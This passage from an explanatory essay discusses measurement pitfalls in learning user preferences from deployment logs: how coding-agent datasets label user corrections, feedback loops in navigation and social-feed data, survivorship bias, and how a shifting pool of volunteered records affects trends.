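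*SWE-WhatIf* (2026) labels these cases differently. "Corrected" means the agent got something wrong, and "redirected" means the user changed the approach or the task because of what the agent did. But a language model assigned the labels in the user study, and it would have to guess which one fits a message as short as "Make it green". Asking the user a one-line question at that point, such as "Did you want green from the start?", would often show which label is right.

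The two sets of labels also treat missing information differently. If a developer adds that the company's servers run an old version of Python, *SWE-chat* would probably count this as a correction, but *SWE-WhatIf* would not count it as an objection if the agent had no way of knowing. The *SWE-WhatIf* rule is fairer for scoring inference, since no system can infer what nothing in the conversation indicates, but the *SWE-chat* rule can help show how often an agent should have asked a question before starting.

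A session without objections isn't necessarily a success. The user may have repaired the code by hand, failed to notice a mistake or given up.

### What the logs leave out

A deployed system influences the behaviour it records. In the Google Maps data, the app was giving directions during every trip. Suppose 60% of drivers follow whatever it suggests, and the rest divide evenly between routes A and B. Then 80% of trips will use A if the app suggests A, but only 20% will if it suggests B. The drivers have the same preferences in both cases, but a system trained on the logs would learn opposite ones. The hand-penalised baseline matched fewer than half of the real trips, so drivers weren't simply following that formula. But the researchers don't report which routes the app suggested, which makes it hard to tell whether drivers preferred a route or just followed the app. Randomly choosing which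 drivers are shown A and which are shown B would help.

Milli and colleagues describe a slower version of this problem. They used recent tweets from followed accounts as a baseline because people choose whom to follow. But over the years the algorithm influences those choices by deciding which accounts people see, so the baseline may already include some of its effects.

Logs also underrepresent the people a system serves worst, because those people tend to stop using it. Suppose 60 of 100 users are satisfied with an assistant and 40 aren't, and 30 of the dissatisfied users leave. A survey of the remaining 70 would find 86% satisfied, although the assistant hadn't improved. Training the next version on records from those who stayed would also fit it mostly to people the first version already suited. In an A/B test, researchers can reduce this problem by counting everyone they assigned to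 each version, including those who stopped using it. They would still need to contact some of the people who left to find out what they had wanted.

Outsiders can rarely check any of this, because companies hold most of the records. Google can't release its trip data for privacy reasons, and Benomar and colleagues didn't release the results of the shop's tests. Milli and colleagues didn't need Twitter's cooperation, because they had volunteers install a browser extension that collected their feeds, and they made their data available to other researchers. But the volunteers were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

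Volunteered records can also change as new people join. Between April and September 2026, *SWE-chat* grew from 205 code repositories to 707, and the share of sessions using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, fell from 85% to 68.8%. The collection's measure of coding efficiency rose from 44.3% to 59.4% over the same period. Agents may have become better at doing what developers wanted, but the later figure also comes from a different mix of developers and tools.
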